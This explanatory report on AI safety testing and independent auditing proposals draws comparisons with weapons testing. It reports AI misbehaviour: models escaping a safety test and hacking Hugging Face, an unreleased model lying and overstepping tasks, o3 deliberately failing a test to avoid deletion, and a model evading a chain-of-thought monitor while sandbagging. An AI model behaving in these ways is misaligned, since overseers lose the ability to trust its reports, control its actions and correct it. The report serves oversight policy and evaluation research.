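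Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement. It said it routinely tried out custom versions, and denied training its models on test questions. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its own rules. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the company's results had been "fudged a little bit". LeCun had fallen out with Meta's new AI leadership, but he had also been in a position to know.

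A developer wants a high score on tests like these but may prefer a low one on tests of dangerous abilities. A low score is easier to get without breaking any rule, because the testers only have to try less hard. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations set a lower bound on a model's abilities and that better prompts or longer runs might reveal more. Advertising reduces the incentive to seek low scores, since a company that promotes its model as excellent at programming will struggle to present it as very bad at hacking.

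### Government results that stayed private

In October 2024, at a security conference near Washington, the US standards agency NIST helped run a red-teaming exercise on several AI systems, including one of Meta's Llama models. Over two days, the participants found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for instance by leaking personal data. They also found that parts of NIST's guide to AI risks were too vague to apply. NIST never published the report on the exercise.

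Wired revealed this in August 2025. Unnamed sources said NIST had held back several AI documents at the end of the Biden administration because officials feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. The government gave Wired no explanation. If the sources are right, officials suppressed the report to avoid a political dispute before anyone had ordered them to. The 139 faults probably mattered little after a year because the companies had replaced the systems, but the criticism of NIST's guide would have stayed useful for longer.

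Other government tests are secret for better reasons. Since 2024, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Only people with clearances know which answers would be dangerous, and publishing the questions could reveal secrets. Anthropic and the agency also built a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic reported caught about 95% of harmful test questions without a false alarm. Outsiders cannot judge how hard those questions were, but Anthropic and the agency could still publish the number of tests and the scoring rule.

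### Staff who resigned

Several safety staff left the leading companies in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models low-risk.

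By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's departure bears more directly on evaluations, because someone in his post sees how test results are written up for publication. But in his public accusation he criticized the company's culture and did not identify a result that OpenAI hid or changed. People who resign in protest are also a biased sample of staff, since colleagues who think the tests are sound have no reason to announce it.

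### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. The company had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

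This is strong evidence that a developer's own tests can affect its decisions. OpenAI's staff ran the tests and reported a bad result, and its managers gave up a planned product because of it. By contrast, the managers of the DarkStar aircraft overruled their testers, and the Army bought the first Sergeant York guns before anyone had tested them realistically. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to go ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

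OpenAI had slowed down before. In the summer, some of its models broke out of a safety test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack a week later and then paused the training of new models for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Anthropic insisted that month that its own safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down.

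The cancellation probably cost OpenAI less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and GPT-6.2 Astra followed seven weeks later. A model that lies to its users and opens applications without permission is also a bad product, so OpenAI had some commercial reason to cancel it. The decision would have been harder if customers had loved the model and it had failed only a test for a rare catastrophe. OpenAI's phrase also doesn't specify what the standard was or how far the model fell short of it, so outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that the cancelled model failed.

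Cancelling a release also does not remove the risk inside the company. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in testing at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with the wrong aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI has partly accepted this point and now requires new models of this class to pass tests of their behaviour before most of its own staff can use them.

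### When the model recognises the test

A language model may pick up clues that it is being tested, such as an implausible company name or a task that seems designed to tempt it, and then behave differently. A torpedo cannot do this, because it cannot tell a fishing net from a battleship or detect that it is being observed. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. It requires only that the model's output depends on such clues, not that the model is conscious.

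The nearest precedent comes from the car industry. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the exhaust fumes. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but the same result can arise without anyone intending it. In one experiment, researchers bred digital organisms and removed those that multiplied too fast during periodic checks. The survivors multiplied slowly during the checks and fast the rest of the time. Training an AI model also rewards whatever behaviour scores well, so it could similarly produce a model that behaves differently when tested.

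Kovařík and colleagues use a simple calculation to show how much less informative tests can be when a model recognises them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a coding model is "misaligned", meaning that it would sometimes write insecure code on purpose, and that a misaligned model would do so in 1% of tasks. The developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no such code. A misaligned model would have only a 0.004% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing them all, so the chance that this one is misaligned falls from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned model could always recognise a test and behave well in it, it would pass every time, and the chance would stay at 50%.

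Real models are somewhere in between. O'Brien cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. If the imaginary misaligned model recognised tests at the same rate and behaved well whenever it did, only 200 of the 1,000 tests would provide any evidence. It would pass all 200 with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, so a model that passed would still have a 12% chance of being misaligned. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it was in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, so a tester who looked for such remarks would have missed most of the cases in which it recognised one.

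There is some evidence that models can change their behaviour when they recognise a test, although recognising one does not prove that they do. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. According to O'Brien, it worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. The note made the link between score and deletion unusually obvious, so the experiment shows that this can happen but does not establish how often it does.

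OpenAI tested whether anyone would notice if GPT-6 Astra deliberately did badly on an evaluation. It gave Astra and another model, Sol, 400 multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects, asked each question three times, and told the models to do badly. Both models' accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. A separate AI system then read their chains of thought for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, this system still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. Astra was following instructions, so the result is evidence that it can hide deliberate underperformance, but not that it tends to.

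Astra falsified data in only 0.17% of runs of one task, compared with 36% for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. The low falsification rate could come from a very honest model or from a less honest one that noticed the test, and Apollo could not determine which in its three days with Astra.

More realistic tests help. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to AI models and had Astra and Sol each continue from the same point, with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. The simulation was more convincing than Apollo's tests, but Astra's reasoning still mentioned a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with less than 1% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still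 had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness of being tested therefore does not explain Astra's better score, though unstated awareness still could.

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the danger. In AISI's hacking exercise, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked forbidden targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. At the time of the report, AISI was still running experiments to determine which explanation fits Astra.

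## Proposals for independent AI auditing

An AI company can currently choose its outside testers, decide how many days they get and decline to invite them again. Several proposals made in 2026 would change some of this. The weapon cases suggest five questions about each proposal. Who appoints and pays the evaluator? What data and access to the model does the evaluator get? Who sets the success criterion, and when? Who may publish the findings? Who can stop a release?

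Many proposals call for an "audit", which is broader than a safety evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, along with continuing assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. An evaluator might measure how often a model helps with a dangerous request. An auditor would also check whether the company runs the safeguards it describes, which would require non-public information. Most outside assessments today use only publicly available information and products.

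### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

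Each company therefore hires its own auditor, and presumably pays it. The company also sets the standards, which need not exist until a month after it appoints the auditor. The delay is harmless if the auditor spends that month learning how the company works. But if the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be checking its own advice.

The published commitments do not specify what the auditor may see, who may read the findings or when the audit must end. A company could meet every deadline with an auditor who had examined very little. The commitments also do not give the auditor the power to stop a release.

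The accord's advantage is speed. If the companies meet the deadlines, all six will have auditors about three months after signing, while Congress is still debating. Even an auditor without formal powers may notice something that staff have missed. Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments were not enough. It asked for mandatory, independent audits and government safety standards in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

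### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three main bills in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system of independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Trahan's revised version keeps independent verification organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. An auditor could then determine whether a company had followed its own policy, but would have no federal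 standard for judging whether that policy was too weak.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill also relies on independent organisations, but it would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without officials' approval. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. It would reverse the usual burden of proof, because officials could block a model without proving that it is dangerous.

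The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before the companies use them internally or release them. Checking models before internal use matters because the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. The bill would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Having to pay for damage gives a company a reason to look for faults early, as Intel did, but may also make it reluctant to record what it finds.

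Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the government could fine violators and use emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI released two leading models less than eleven weeks apart in the autumn of 2026.

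Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

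A fixed threshold makes it harder for officials to block a model for political reasons. But evaluators can rarely show that a disaster is imminent. AISI, for example, could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets because it had noticed they were simulated. A result like that justifies caution but would probably not meet Anthropic's test. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic told Politico that the policies were sensible and that it had been advocating them to federal and state lawmakers since June.

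### Examiners inside the company

Schiff had called for independent monitors inside AI companies before introducing the MONITOR Act. Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress would have to require these monitors so that they covered every company.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows most directly from weapons oversight. It proposes placing federal examiners in the leading AI companies, with full access to facilities and models. Its precedents include bank supervision and the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff work inside weapons factories. Within six months, government agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories, with safeguards for each level. AI for high-risk military missions would need independent tests before use, and contractors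 would have to disclose known risks and the limits of their own tests.

The framework overstates the Pentagon's rigor by assuming that a new weapon must pass independent testing before it reaches the field. The Army bought its first Sergeant York guns before any realistic test. But the same case supports the idea of resident examiners. An examiner who worked in the developer's building would have seen more than the Army officials who visited for two days a quarter, but might also have come to identify with the engineers. Moving examiners to another company every few years would reduce that risk.

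The table compares the proposals. A dash means that the published descriptions leave the point open.

| Proposal | Evaluator | Access | Who sets the standard | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditor hired by the company | – | The company, by 31 January 2027 | The company |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisation | – | No binding federal standard | The government |
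| MONITOR Act | Independent organisation | – | – | The government, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | Models before internal use or release | The government | The commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluator, whom the company may pay | – | – | The government, for severe and imminent risks |
| Framework with resident examiners | Federal examiners inside the company | Full access to facilities and models | Government agencies | – |

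The descriptions give even less detail about who may publish the evaluators' findings. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but such a report would not inform the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can now strongly influence what an assessment based on non-public information covers, when it appears, and whether it appears. If a law leaves publication to officials, they may withhold results too, as the Pentagon did with its test reports in 2026.

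### Public tests and secret tests

Publishing a safety test in full can ruin it, because developers train models on much of the internet and the published questions and answers can end up in the training data. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a check of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. The samples were small, but such a split would almost never happen by chance.

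Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions in some field and has memorised the answers to 30 of a test's 100 questions. It gets those 30 right and 40% of the other 70, so it scores 58%. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A leaked test of safeguards can do more serious harm by making a model look safer than it is. If the developer trains the model to refuse the 100 dangerous requests in the test, it may score perfectly and still help with others.

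Secrecy also encourages developers to improve an AI model in general instead of preparing it for the test. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which an employer judges a worker by one of two sets of priorities, chosen at random. The worker has to put effort into both kinds of task, as a developer would if it did not know which dangers a test would emphasise. The result depends on assumptions, including that the worker dislikes risk.

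Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret test measures what its owner claims. Scale AI, for example, ranks models with unpublished questions and also sells training data to developers. Its customers' models might score well because the training data resemble the test, even if nobody cheats.

Truong and colleagues recommend a compromise in which evaluators keep a test's questions and answers private but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The College Board does roughly this with its American college admissions tests, keeping current questions secret but publishing the tests' specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST has tested face recognition software on images that the makers never see, and published the error rates.

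The paper is less clear about scoring. It proposes hiding "scoring thresholds" but elsewhere lists scoring criteria among the things evaluators should disclose. A hidden threshold is easy to change after the result is known, so evaluators should publish it before the test, even if they keep every question secret.

Even then, outsiders must trust that the private questions fit the published design and that the evaluators marked the answers correctly. Evaluators can partly address this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the questions and answer key before the test. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the evaluators retire and release the questions, anyone can confirm that they are the originals. A second evaluator could also write new questions from the same design and check whether the scores agree.

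The public must also trust the developer not to keep the test questions. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every question evaluators give it. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but the developer would then have to give them the model's weights, its most valuable secret.

Hidden questions do not prevent selective reporting either. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on LMArena's Chatbot Arena ranking and published only the strongest result. Among 27 equally good versions, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level by luck alone. Requiring developers to register every attempt would expose selective reporting.

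Some researchers reject the compromise and argue for full openness. They say that hiding any part of a test favours insiders, and that evaluators should deal with leaks by continually writing new tests. This works for school mathematics, but nobody should publish questions about how to make a virus more dangerous, even after evaluators stop using them.

### Staged tests for national security

The Pentagon already separates developmental tests from operational ones, and Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposes doing the same for frontier AI. A model would first go through developmental tests in a controlled environment. Operational tests would then begin with unclassified information, few permissions and low real-world stakes, which the agency would gradually raise. If the model behaved worryingly at any stage, testers would return it to developmental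 testing.

Before the tests, agencies would decide what results they expected, and afterwards they would compare the actual results with these. Until new official guidance was ready, they could write acceptable failure rates into contracts for prototypes. The Army had a criterion for the Sergeant York, but its evaluators disagreed after the tests about which trials to count, so agencies should also set the rules for excluding trials in advance.

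The agency should also limit retests. Suppose it accepts at most one serious violation in 1,000 tasks. A model with exactly that violation rate has a 5% chance of completing 2,994 tasks without a violation (0.999²⁹⁹⁴), so about 3,000 clean tasks are reasonable evidence that a model's rate is lower. But if the agency retests the model after each failure and the developer's repairs don't lower the rate, the model has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The agency therefore needs to apply stricter criteria to later tests or require evidence that the developer has fixed the cause.

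Granting a model permissions in stages limits the damage from early mistakes. But a model that behaves well with few permissions may not do so with many, especially if it can recognise the easier stages as tests.

### Researchers without an invitation

Academics and independent researchers can test a public model without being hired by the company that made it. They choose their own questions and success criteria, and can publish without asking the company. But they see only the product, and the company may close their accounts for breaking its terms of use. Testing whether a model will help with a crime usually means asking it to, which those terms may forbid.

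*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for research done in good faith, provided the researchers disclose faults responsibly. Computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the federal anti-hacking law over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a study of whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because bad advice is not a security flaw.

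A company can reasonably worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, as long as the company could not reject someone merely for having criticised it. Protecting researchers would cost little compared with an audit, but it would not give anyone access to an unreleased model. Employees who report problems from inside would still need whistleblower protection.

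### Cost, security, skills and independence

Developers can reasonably object that audits delay useful products. The Pentagon test office generally did not cause significant delays, but AI companies work to much shorter schedules. Evaluators can save time by starting while the model is still in development. SecureBio's early findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, let OpenAI correct a weakness before release. This requires early access, so a company that brings in auditors only in the last week before release is partly responsible for the delay. Limiting the strictest duties to the largest developers, as the original FRONTIER Act would, spares small companies most of the expense.

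Giving auditors access to an unreleased model creates a security risk, because each additional person with access could steal the model or leak its weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for access that is both "deep" and "secure". Auditors could work on the company's premises and machines, with a record of everything they open and no right to take copies. They would be a small addition to the many employees who already have such access. However, the company could watch what the auditors examine, so they would at least need a private place to keep their notes and test questions.

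The shortage of skilled evaluators is harder to solve. The people best able to examine frontier models often work for the companies that build them, and six companies are now looking for auditors by the same date. If the government placed 20 examiners in each company, it would need 120, nearly as many as the 126 civilian posts in the Pentagon test office before the 2025 cuts. A smaller team could concentrate on the most dangerous abilities, but it might lack expertise in some of them, just as the test office's remaining staff lacked expertise in some weapons after the cuts.

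Auditors may also depend on their clients. Anthropic's draft forbids payment that depends on the results, but a company could still hire a more lenient auditor the following year, and every auditor would know that. The Pentagon's practice suggests a better arrangement, in which a weapon's program pays for the operational test but does not choose who runs it. Congress could charge developers a fee and let the Commerce Department assign evaluators for a fixed term.

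Government evaluators would not need to please the company, but their superiors might want a model released before an election or ahead of a foreign competitor. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary, a political appointee, would decide whether to block a release. Congress could require the evaluators to send their findings to lawmakers and the secretary at the same time, similar to the rule for the Pentagon test office's annual report. The secretary could still approve the model, but lawmakers would know what the evaluators had found.
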